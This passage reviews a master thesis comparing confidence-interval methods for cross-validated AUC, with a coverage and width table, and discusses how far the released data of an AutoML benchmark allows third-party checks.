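Rosenthal (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for cross-validation (Master Thesis Write-up)*, compared intervals for cross-validated models without any selection. Max Westphal, who has worked with Brannath on evaluating several models at once, supervised the thesis. Rosenthal simulated data from 12 distributions and drew configurations at random instead of tuning them. The target was the average performance of the models that cross-validation trains. These are some of the results for two-sided 95% intervals for AUC:

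| Method | Coverage, 100 items | Width, 100 items | Coverage, 500 items | Width, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald formula on the pooled predictions | 77.5% | 0.23 | 79.5% | 0.09 |
| Bootstrap of folds, then of items within them | 93.2% | 0.34 | 91.3% | 0.13 |
| Approximate correction for dependence between folds | 94.1% | 0.50 | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Mixed model with a random effect for each fold | 98.1% | 0.61 | 95.9% | 0.31 |

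The Wald interval missed the true value more than 20% of the time even though there was no winner's curse. This is partly because its standard error is meant for proportions, not AUC. Rosenthal also found problems with 100 items when only 20% were positive, because the validation folds contained too few positive items. The naive bootstrap's failures in the AutoML benchmark may therefore come partly from the difficulty of estimating AUC with few items, not only from selection.

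Paraschakis and colleagues released the labels, folds, predictions and code for the AutoML benchmark, so a third party could check much of it without a JADBio license. These are enough to look for the suspected tilting fault and to score the bounds differently. Testing MABT as designed would require new training runs, because the published predictions come from cross-validation and not from models refitted on a separate learning set.
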